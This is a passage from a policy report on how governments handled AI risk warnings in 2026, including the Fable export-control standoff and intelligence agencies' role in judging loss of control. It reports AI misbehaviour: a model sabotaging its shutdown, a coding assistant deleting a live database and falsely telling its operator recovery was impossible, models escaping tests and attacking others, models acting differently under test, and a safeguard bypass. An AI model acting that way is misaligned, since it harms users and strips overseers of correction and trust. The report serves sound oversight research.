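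| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington |
| Tuesday 16 June | Talks end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not mention a recall, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

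### Two versions of the same Friday

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Nolan's summary of a 13 June Politico account, senior officials said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

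People close to Anthropic say the company heard of a "national security threat" without prior notice or details, and did not refuse to resolve the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter also gave no specifics.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The letter came almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline. Amodei spent part of that day arguing that the bypass was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn could easily have taken that as a refusal.

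The two sides also disagree about the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's launch, while an official says the company knew a bypass could happen and released the model anyway. Both may be right, because Anthropic said at the launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible.

The evidence on the flaw's seriousness favours Anthropic, although most of it comes through the company. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could produce what Amazon had got from Fable. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and found both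 versions extraordinarily strong. Officials have not published their own evidence.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed scale for rating such flaws. Amodei and Bessent could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions, much as Kent and his reader did over "serious possibility". Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

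Secret intelligence may also have been behind the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about Fable. It is unclear why White House officials suspected this, so their suspicion can't be counted as an intelligence warning that worked.

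To bring the models back online, Anthropic built a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious flaws, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

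### "Not years, it is months"

Ten days after the order, the heads of six cyber security agencies published a joint statement. Two of the agencies were American, the NSA's cyber security directorate and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to fundamentally change both attack and defence, on a timeline they put at months rather than years.

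The agencies addressed the statement to the leaders of companies and other organisations, and wanted their boards to treat hacking as a business risk, not just a technical one. They asked these leaders to install security fixes faster, disconnect systems that need not be online, replace software that its makers no longer support, restrict access to critical systems, rehearse for a breach and use AI in their defences. The agencies acknowledged that none of these actions was new. They also called for products that are secure by design, but proposed no limit on the companies that build frontier models and asked nothing of governments.

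Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and found that it mostly restated core security advice. The agencies named no model and used no standard terms for likelihood, although Britain's NCSC, one of the signatories, had used such terms throughout its May 2025 forecast.

Little of what followed can be traced to the statement. In mid-July the White House launched a clearinghouse for the government and companies to deal with software flaws, but Trump had already ordered it on 2 June. Some companies may have patched their software faster because of the warning, but only their own records could show this.

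### Why officials acted on one of them

| | Amazon's warning | Five Eyes statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The head of a major investor in Anthropic | The heads of six government agencies |
| Audience | The official in charge of the problem | Company leaders in general |
| Content | A demonstrated flaw in one product | A trend in all frontier models |
| Legal lever | Export controls, by letter | None sought |
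| Who would pay | One company and its customers | Every organisation, a little |
| Time pressure | The public already had the model | Months |

Jassy had advantages that Meyer found in successful warners, including direct access to the right official. His warning also appeared to go against Amazon's interest, since the company stood to lose if Anthropic suffered, so officials could not easily dismiss it as self-serving. Several other companies were raising concerns at the same time. But a good source was not enough on its own. The NSA had as much authority on hacking as anyone and reportedly wanted the same export controls before Fable's release, yet it did not get them until Amazon had produced a demonstration and the model was in public use.

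Jassy's call with Bessent suggests that specificity also mattered. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'. The government acted on the particular flaw the next day but left the other companies' models alone. Both parts of the message had the same speaker, listener and day, so this is a better comparison than the one with the Five Eyes. It supports Dahl's view that specific warnings are the ones that work. An official gave Axios another reason for leaving the other models alone, which was that none on the market exceeded the level Mythos had set.

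Export controls also gave the government something it could do in an afternoon, because Lutnick needed no vote in Congress and no hearing. By contrast, no single letter could have made thousands of organisations patch their software. Whether Lutnick had the legal power is less certain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems open to the public and might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. These doubts did not delay the result that night, because Anthropic complied within five hours.

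The order complicates the idea that officials avoid actions that cost American companies money. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that such restrictions could harm the whole American industry's finances. The order also hurt allies. One expert complained in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) that it barred British and Canadian researchers at Anthropic from their own work, and French and British politicians took it as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI.

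But the government could reverse the order at any time, and Sacks expected the matter to be "easily resolved". If the warning is wrong, a precaution that can be undone in 18 days will do much less harm than a permanent ban on training larger models. Most of the immediate cost also fell on one company, whose rivals could keep selling.

Time pressure also favored quick action. Anthropic had already made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people, so if the danger was real, every hour of delay added to it. When a warning is about the coming months, readers can put off acting for another week.

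The Amazon and Five Eyes warnings differed in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Fable case shows that an American government committed to winning the race with China could restrict an American model within a day. It can't show how often such warnings succeed, because the press wouldn't have reported an executive's call that led to no action. Since the Five Eyes agencies didn't ask governments to do anything, the lack of a policy response doesn't mean that governments ignored the warning.

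A fast response does not mean the warning deserved it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government recalled a product over something that weaker models could already do. The recall would then be an over-reaction of the kind Meyer says scholars seldom count.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The administration may have acted because Anthropic had built the model. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never before given an American business. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

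Officials' comments give this explanation some support. One told Axios, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the matter if the model could not be made secure. The order also left a comparable model alone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. In earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and the April version of Mythos had done so more often. Officials therefore had some reason to treat the two models differently, but perhaps not enough to justify so large a difference.

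There is also good evidence against the theory. Reuters reported that the Pentagon dispute had been easing in parts of the government just before the order. Officials had also approved a long list of foreign organisations for access to Mythos, which would be odd if they wanted to punish the company. The White House denies any link with the dispute, though its denial proves little.

Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a summit that month. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) takes the OpenAI case to show that Anthropic was not being singled out.

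OpenAI received a request before its launch and was cleared for a broad release on 8 July, while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline and a threat of prosecution. Timing explains some of the difference, because a government can ask for a delay only before a launch. The quarrel between Anthropic and the government may explain the rest. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". By these accounts, the flaw alone did not bring the order. Officials also decided that they couldn't rely on the company's assurances, and after months of conflict they decided this quickly. The quarrel therefore explains the harshness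 of the response better than it explains officials' concern about the flaw.

### Licensing in practice

An AI licensing system would require companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model. Trump disclaimed any such requirement in the June order. A second article in Just Security notes that the order cites no law that would allow licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it.

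Many observers think the country has such a system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary scheme was involuntary from the start. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar view from the political left. It accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that after the Fable order no company could treat a White House request as optional. One official had told Axios that any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the administration. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was also deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases.

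The critics are right about the effect on the leading companies, but this system lacks the published standards and appeal process of an ordinary licensing system. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Without such procedures, companies may become less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government, which would leave officials with fewer warnings.

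When the Gladstone report proposed licences for training large models in 2024, the idea seemed politically hopeless. Two years later, the government had gained something like a veto over releases without passing a law, because it was responding to a danger that officials already understood. The veto is narrow. The tests that Trump ordered measure hacking skill, so a model that deceives its developers but is mediocre at hacking could pass. The veto also applies only when a company wants to release a model. The OpenAI models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face were still experimental, so a check at release would have come too late to stop them.

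## Can intelligence agencies judge a risk created by companies at home?

American intelligence agencies can judge only part of the risk from advanced AI, because they exist mainly to watch foreign threats. They can study what Chinese laboratories are building and how foreign hackers use American models. But loss of control may begin inside an American company, where analysts have little authority to look and few colleagues who could interpret what they found. When experimental models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned of it from OpenAI rather than from an intelligence agency.

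### What the law lets analysts study

Under the National Security Act of 1947, intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which is work against foreign spies and saboteurs. In 2004 Congress broadened the Act's definition of "national intelligence" to cover information gathered inside or outside the United States about threats to the country, its people, its property or its interests. The definition doesn't require the threat to be foreign, so a lawyer could argue that the agencies may already assess a dangerous AI model in San Francisco.

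A bill before the Senate would weaken that argument. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 609 would limit the definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and that of "national intelligence" to foreign threats. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May 2026 and reported it to the full Senate in August.

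The five Republican senators who explained the change, including the chairman, Tom Cotton, gave reasons unrelated to AI. They wrote that under President Biden the agencies had strayed into "purely domestic activities". They complained that the National Counterterrorism Center had analysed terrorism with no foreign link, and that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had supported a short-lived board on disinformation. The bill would stop both practices. It would also bar the Homeland Security office from collecting information on "U.S. persons", a term that in intelligence rules normally covers American companies as well as citizens. The director of national intelligence would have no police or subpoena powers, so could not force a company to hand over its test results.

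The bill has eleven sections on AI. Several cover the agencies' own use of it, with provisions for labelling AI output in targeting and studying whether AI could cause an accidental escalation. Another would create a test-bed where outside researchers could examine models before release. The committee's summary lists no section that would require analysts to assess whether an American company might lose control of a model. The committee does want counterintelligence officials to exchange information with AI companies, but that exchange would cover foreign theft, sabotage and misuse.

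Some domestic cases would still qualify. Tampering with a model by foreign spies would be a matter for counterintelligence, and an attack by an escaped AI agent might look like foreign hacking until someone traced it. The committee would let the two counterterrorism offices respond to a terrorist attack of unknown origin, and a similar exception could cover an unexplained AI incident. But that exception would lapse once investigators found that the incident had started at home, which is when an assessment of loss of control would need to begin.

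British law is looser, because the Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security in general and lists foreign agents as only one of the threats. This may be one reason the head of MI5 could speak more plainly than his American counterparts did about AI systems escaping human control. The looser law helps less than it might, because most of the companies MI5 would need to study are American.

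### Few experts and no enemy

Even with clear authority, the agencies would struggle to find people for the work. CNAS found in 2025 that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". The Senate bill would create a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies and bring the experience back. This is a sensible step, but it would build expertise slowly.

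Analysts' usual methods also work poorly here, because with loss of control there may be no hostile leader whose orders they could intercept. Reading the developers' email would reveal what the developers believed about their model, but those beliefs could be wrong. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is the closest equivalent to an intercept, but this reasoning doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

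Analysts would therefore need to have someone run the model many times, under varied conditions, and count how often it breaks its instructions. Scientists do this kind of experiment better than spies and have taken on most of the work.

### Who looks instead

The table compares the main sources of warning about American models. All of them depend on the companies' cooperation, or are the companies.

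| Source | What it may see | Whom it tells | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to share | Developers and other agencies; sometimes the public | Anything a company holds back |
| AI Security Institute, in Britain's science ministry | Models that developers agree to share | Ministers, developers and the public | Anything a company holds back |
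| NSA, including its AI Security Center | Models submitted under the voluntary scheme of June 2026 | Officials with clearances, and developers | Dangers other than hacking |
| AI companies | Everything about their own models | Largely whom they choose | Rivals' models; faults they would rather not find |

CNAS wanted the government to make CAISI its lead agency for AI risks and fund it adequately, and asked Congress to protect company employees who report dangers. The administration instead gave the NSA the central role in its new testing scheme. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta,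 *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

The intelligence agency with perhaps the best formal access to American models was built by Congress and presidents to intercept foreign communications. It examines these models by invitation and only to test their hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Outsiders can't check even the hacking tests. The White House did not disclose what they measure, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objects that when one official sets a standard and applies it in secret, no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes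 that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Their review would take time, though, and the government gets at most 30 days with a model before the first outside partners receive it.

So far, the public has learned most about loss of control from company disclosures. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, Anthropic described three cases on 30 July, and Britain's AI Security Institute published an incident report on 4 August. The accounts varied widely in detail and rigour because there was no standard form for them. Campaign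 groups, a House subcommittee and state attorneys general then responded, all working from what the companies had chosen to publish. The campaign groups asked the White House and Congress for an investigation, the subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

### How indications and warning works

Intelligence agencies do have a method that could help. American analysts developed "indications and warning" after the Second World War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. It has four steps:

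1. Describe the event you fear.
2. List the signs that would probably come before it.
3. Decide in advance which signs, or how many, will raise the level of alarm.
4. Name the person who must be told at each level, and what that person will do.

The signs of an invasion might be fuel depots near the border, field hospitals and cancelled leave, any one of which could be part of an exercise. Analysts list the signs beforehand so that they can't explain away each one as it appears, and so that officials agree on what a given level means before they are under pressure.

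*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which IST published in February, applies the method to AI. The American military defines an indicator as information reflecting "the intention or capability of an adversary". Because there is no adversary here, the paper instead uses types of behaviour by an AI system as its indicators.

**The scenario.** An AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the harm.

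The paper lists seven warning signs: scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to obey), manipulation of people, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, taking resources or access without permission, pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. An indicator is a sign that analysts have decided to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of that sign. In a Palisade Research experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in later tests but did not stop it in every model.

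**The thresholds.** The scale has six levels, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents in real use; two or more signs together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; concealment; measurable harm |
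| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, correction doesn't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

One of the paper's examples shows how much these thresholds leave to judgement. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find three of the seven signs in it, along with concealment and real damage, which are criteria for level 4, so two careful analysts could disagree by two levels. A sceptic might not count the case at all, seeing a badly built product rather than a system hiding its mistakes. The paper takes no position on which level applies today.

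The scale doesn't specify who declares a level or who must respond. Britain's terrorism threat levels are cited as a model, but the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre is responsible for setting those. Without an equivalent body for AI, a company could declare level 2, a testing institute level 3 and the White House no level at all, and none of them would be breaking a rule.

The paper acknowledges three limits: future systems may fail in ways that nobody has listed, the systems may already be in use everywhere by level 4, and AI can act faster than people can respond. Its own evidence suggests a fourth. Some models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested, so a quiet period could mean that the danger has fallen or that the model has become better at passing tests. An army can also hide its preparations, but it has to move fuel and soldiers to invade, and nobody yet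 knows whether loss of control requires any similarly unavoidable step.

### What practitioners expect

People who write and read threat assessments ought to be among the first to hear of any clear signs of loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 such people for the September report. IST recruited them through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for completing more than 70 mostly multiple-choice questions. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online, between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

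About 87% of the group had worked in government, for a median of ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. Only 21% of those with government experience, or about 20 people, had served in an intelligence agency.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match people in every field? | Median 2032; 80% said by 2035 |
| When will it far surpass them? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
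| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% put it at 10% or more; most put it lower |
| How much catastrophic risk is acceptable in return for AI leadership? | 35% said under 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
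| Will reliable warning signs come before AI matches people? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |

The median of 33% is striking but hard to interpret, because "outside human control" could describe a model that escapes for an afternoon or one that nobody can ever stop. Respondents gave much lower odds for a catastrophe, so many of them must have had something milder in mind. Their answers also clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the median describes few of them. Despite their concern about control, respondents most often ranked deliberate misuse by foreign adversaries among their top three threats (72%), while 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

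The report gives most prominence to comparing the risk of catastrophe that experts expect with the risk they would accept. Only 56 people answered both questions, and 61% of them put the expected risk at or above their own limit. Of the 56, 25 expected more risk than they would accept, 9 put both in the same range and 22 expected less. The report also states that "most" experts place the risk above their threshold, but 25 out of 56 is 45%. The finding is still uncomfortable, because 25 experienced officials think their country is running an unacceptable risk, but it does not show what the national security profession as a whole thinks.

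The result on warning signs also needs careful reading. Experts split evenly on whether reliable signs would precede an AI system that matched people in every field. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the head of IST, write that experts can't agree whether loss of control would be visible "before it mattered". That is a different question, because a laboratory could see such a system coming and still miss the moment when people lost control of it.

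In written comments, one respondent expected signals but doubted that anyone would be prepared for the larger event. Others described oversight eroding slowly as people forgot what they had handed over to machines, in which case there might be no single moment to warn about. Cyber security specialists also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how people had built the system. On this evidence, respondents do disagree, but partly about what loss of control would look like.

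Respondents were more pessimistic about government. Asked about gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, many said that the government couldn't test AI systems independently and so relied on vendors whose claims it couldn't check. Several also pointed out that there was no procedure for acting on a warning sign. Yet respondents had the most faith in testing, which about three-quarters rated as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

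How far to trust these numbers depends largely on who answered. The authors acknowledge that people who already see AI as an important issue are probably overrepresented, and 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities. Shanahan and Reiner suggest that the sample size guards against bias, but a larger group recruited in the same way would have the same bias. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey as a project partner. It campaigns on the dangers of AI and published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. That support doesn't discredit the results, because IST wrote the questions, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, and published its methods in detail. Putting the same questions to a random sample of officials would still be a useful check.

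The forecasts have weaknesses. Seventeen people gave early, middle and late dates in an impossible order, such as a late date before the middle one. This fits Friedman's finding that officials handle probabilities badly. The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped, so opinions may have changed since.

### Should the agencies get the job?

Agencies would bring some things that the testing institutes lack. Their analysts work under written rules for expressing doubt, recording dissent and explaining changes of mind. They also don't sell AI models. CNAS points out that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. Agencies could also combine scattered evidence. If three laboratories each saw one odd result, none might recognise a pattern. Wohlstetter found this problem in the signals before Pearl Harbor.

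Intelligence agencies also already have a legitimate role in this work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a WIRED report of August 2026 that a leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, had escaped its test environment too. Chinese developers won't invite CAISI to inspect their incident logs. Finding out how carefully those developers test their models is ordinary foreign intelligence work, which section 609 would not affect.

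One objection to letting intelligence agencies study American companies is that they would have to collect private data. IST's working group thinks that tests before release won't be enough for the next generation of models, and wants continuous monitoring of models in use. A company can do this by examining its own records, but if an intelligence agency did it, the government would be reading people's private conversations with chatbots, including their questions about illness, marriage and politics. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church exposed how American agencies had opened citizens' mail and spied on political activists, and the Senate created its intelligence committee in response.

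Republicans and Democrats are both uneasy about domestic intelligence work. Cotton and his Republican colleagues blame the Biden administration for such work. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who voted against the bill, thinks the National Counterterrorism Center's current move into domestic law enforcement endangers Americans' rights. They disagree about who abused the power, but both give reasons not to extend it to AI companies.

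Secrecy would be a problem even if agencies never touched a private conversation. Scientists improve a judgement about a new technology by criticising it, which they can't do if the paper is classified. Wyden, a senator with 25 years on the committee, also complains that its majority refused to vote on, or even discuss, two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. The chairman ruled that the amendments had missed a deadline. Whether or not the ruling was right, Wyden could not get a debate. Officials have a fair reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but they can still publish the method, the results and the odds.

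These objections are strong enough to keep intelligence agencies from collecting information inside American AI companies, but they are much weaker against letting analysts use what civilian testers and the companies already share. Analysts could take measurements from CAISI and the British institute, as they took climate science from the IPCC in 2008, add what they know about Chinese laboratories, and write a single assessment that gives probabilities and records dissents. Its quality would depend on CAISI's access, which companies can withdraw.

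Section 609 could block even this, since a model that fails in California is not a foreign threat. Analysts could then describe how a Chinese company might lose control of its AI, but could not compare that risk with the risk at American companies. A president who read only their work would see loss of control as a Chinese problem, and might conclude that the United States should build AI faster.

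## What makes a warning about AI more likely to be acted on?

A warning about AI is most likely to change policy when it reaches an official who is willing to listen, has the power to act and already has a measure to use. A trusted source and a precise claim help, but governments have done little about several warnings that had both. Most proposed reforms would improve the warnings, and few would give officials more ways to act on them.

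### Seven conditions

Research on failed warnings and the record of past ones suggest seven conditions:

1. A trusted source. The official thinks the person warning knows the subject and has no hidden interest in it.
2. A specific claim. The warning describes what may happen, and either when or how likely it is.
3. A receptive official with authority. Somebody who is ready to listen can also give the order.
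4. An available measure. The official can take a useful step with powers and tools that already exist.
5. A bearable cost. The people who would pay for the step will put up with it.
6. Time to act. Enough time remains for the step to work.
7. A fit with existing aims. The step doesn't require the government to give up something it has publicly promised.

The conditions overlap, since an official who has promised to win a race will see any delay as a setback. The scores in the table are rough judgements affected by hindsight. "Part" means a condition held only partly, or only for some of the officials involved.

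| Warning | Source | Claim | Official | Measure | Cost | Time | Fit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, 1998 | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money and a stockpile |
| Pandemics, 2000–2019 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Programmes, some later cut |
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Little |
| Climate, 2008–2026 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Little that is traceable |
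| Coronavirus, early 2020 | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Late |
| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Part | Limited until the invasion |
| Ecosystem collapse, 2026 | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | Publication |
| AI and nuclear decisions, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Statement with China |
| Dangerous AI capabilities, 2023 | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Executive order, partly reversed |
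| Gladstone, on loss of control, 2024 | Part | Part | No | No | No | Unclear | No | None visible |
| Targeting of Nvidia's chief, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part | None visible for about a year |
| US agencies, on control of AI, March 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Part | None visible |
| Amazon, on Fable, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Models offline in a day |
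| Five Eyes, on AI hacking, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None visible |
| AI company heads, September 2026 | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Unclear | No | Voluntary pledges and a study |

Officials acted substantially in four of the fifteen cases: the 1998 stockpile, the statement on nuclear decisions, Biden's 2023 order and the withdrawal of Fable. In all four, a receptive official had a measure available and time to use it. None of the other eleven cases fully combined a receptive official with an available measure, so both conditions look necessary. Enough time is probably necessary too, although officials also had it in six of the eleven cases where they responded more weakly.

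This reasoning could be circular if officials are judged receptive only because they acted. In two of the cases, however, there is evidence that they were receptive before the warning. Clinton had asked whether a biological attack was possible before the scientists came to see him, and Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos since April, well before Amazon's chief executive called. Ukraine suggests that having a workable measure available matters separately from receptiveness, since American officials believed the warning but had no good way to stop the invasion.

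A trusted source helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Officials had good reason to trust the source of the warning in nine of the eleven cases where the response was weaker, and Clinton's interest began with a novel. It also helps if the response costs little, but the Fable order was expensive for Anthropic, and officials could accept that expense partly because they could reverse the order.

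The cases are mixed on whether specific warnings are more likely to be acted on. Precise warnings about the coronavirus, Ukraine and Nvidia's chief executive brought late or limited responses, whereas Clinton acted on a much vaguer one. Yet when Jassy raised both a particular flaw and a general worry with Bessent, the government acted only on the flaw. Precision may matter most when the response must also be precise, as with an order to withdraw a product, which has to name the product. A vaguer warning may be enough to justify a stockpile, because it protects against many kinds of attack.

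They also disagree about how closely a warning must fit the government's aims. An administration committed to winning the AI race withdrew an American model and sold chips to China against advice. But when warnings flatly contradicted the government's aims, as the coronavirus warnings, the Gladstone report and the company heads' appeal did, officials responded late, weakly or not at all.

By these standards, a warning about loss of control would start at a disadvantage in December 2026. Clayton's task force gives it an audience with some authority, but there is no agreement on the claim. The government's quickest tool is an export-control letter, which is meant to keep foreigners from using a model, not to stop a company from running it.

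### A National Intelligence Estimate on advanced AI

A National Intelligence Estimate on loss of control of AI would mainly supply the specific claim that is missing. Analysts would have to define loss of control, distinguish a model that escapes for a few hours from one that nobody can stop, and estimate the probability of each by a certain date.

Congress could ask the intelligence agencies for an assessment of AI. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its 2027 bill, Senator Michael Bennet writes that the Constitution lets Congress direct the agencies to produce intelligence for its oversight work. Bennet wanted an assessment of settler violence in the West Bank, but his argument applies equally to AI. Pressure from Congress also helped get the agencies to assess climate change.

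Recorded dissents would be particularly useful on a subject that divides experts so sharply. Suppose five agencies put the chance of a serious loss of control within ten years at 2%, 3%, 5%, 30% and 40%. The median is 5% and the average is 16%, so an official who would act at 10% could cite the average to justify acting or the median to justify not acting. The official needs to know that the agencies fall into two camps, and which assumption divides them. If the agencies instead negotiated a single phrase, as Kent's board did in 1951, the official would not see the disagreement.

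Two sections of the bill would create practical obstacles. Section 609 would confine national intelligence to foreign threats. Section 604 would stop the director's office from using its management account to pay for joint analysis with any non-profit that has taken money from a foreign government outside the Five Eyes. This restriction would seem to cover many private universities, where analysts might look for independent AI scientists.

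Congress could write an exception, because the same bill already covers a danger that no adversary causes. Section 614 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) defines a biological threat to include "any naturally occurring infectious disease". A similar definition for AI could include a system that escapes its developers' control by accident.

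Even an excellent estimate can't make an official receptive. Bennet complains that before the attack on Iran in February 2026, senior American decision-makers apparently discounted their own agencies' assessments in favour of Israel's more optimistic projections of how the war would go. A rushed estimate could also do harm, as the one on Iraq did in 2002, so members of Congress who want an estimate would do better to ask for it before they need it for a vote.

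### Deciding on the response in advance

Agreed triggers would commit officials to a particular response once a particular sign appears. They would turn a broad strategic warning, which officials find hard to act on, into a series of narrow ones. Officials would also settle the argument about cost before any company's product is at stake.

Lists of warning signs for loss of control already exist, but a trigger also needs someone to confirm the sign, a response, a time limit and someone who can end the response. In a hypothetical example, if a developer or CAISI confirms that a model has left its test environment and reached other people's computers, the developer stops running it for 14 days. CAISI examines the records, and the commerce secretary then ends or extends the pause and gives reasons in writing. OpenAI's experimental models would have met this test in July 2026.

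Like the Fable order, a short pause is easy to undo, so officials can order one on weaker evidence. They could then require stronger evidence for a longer pause.

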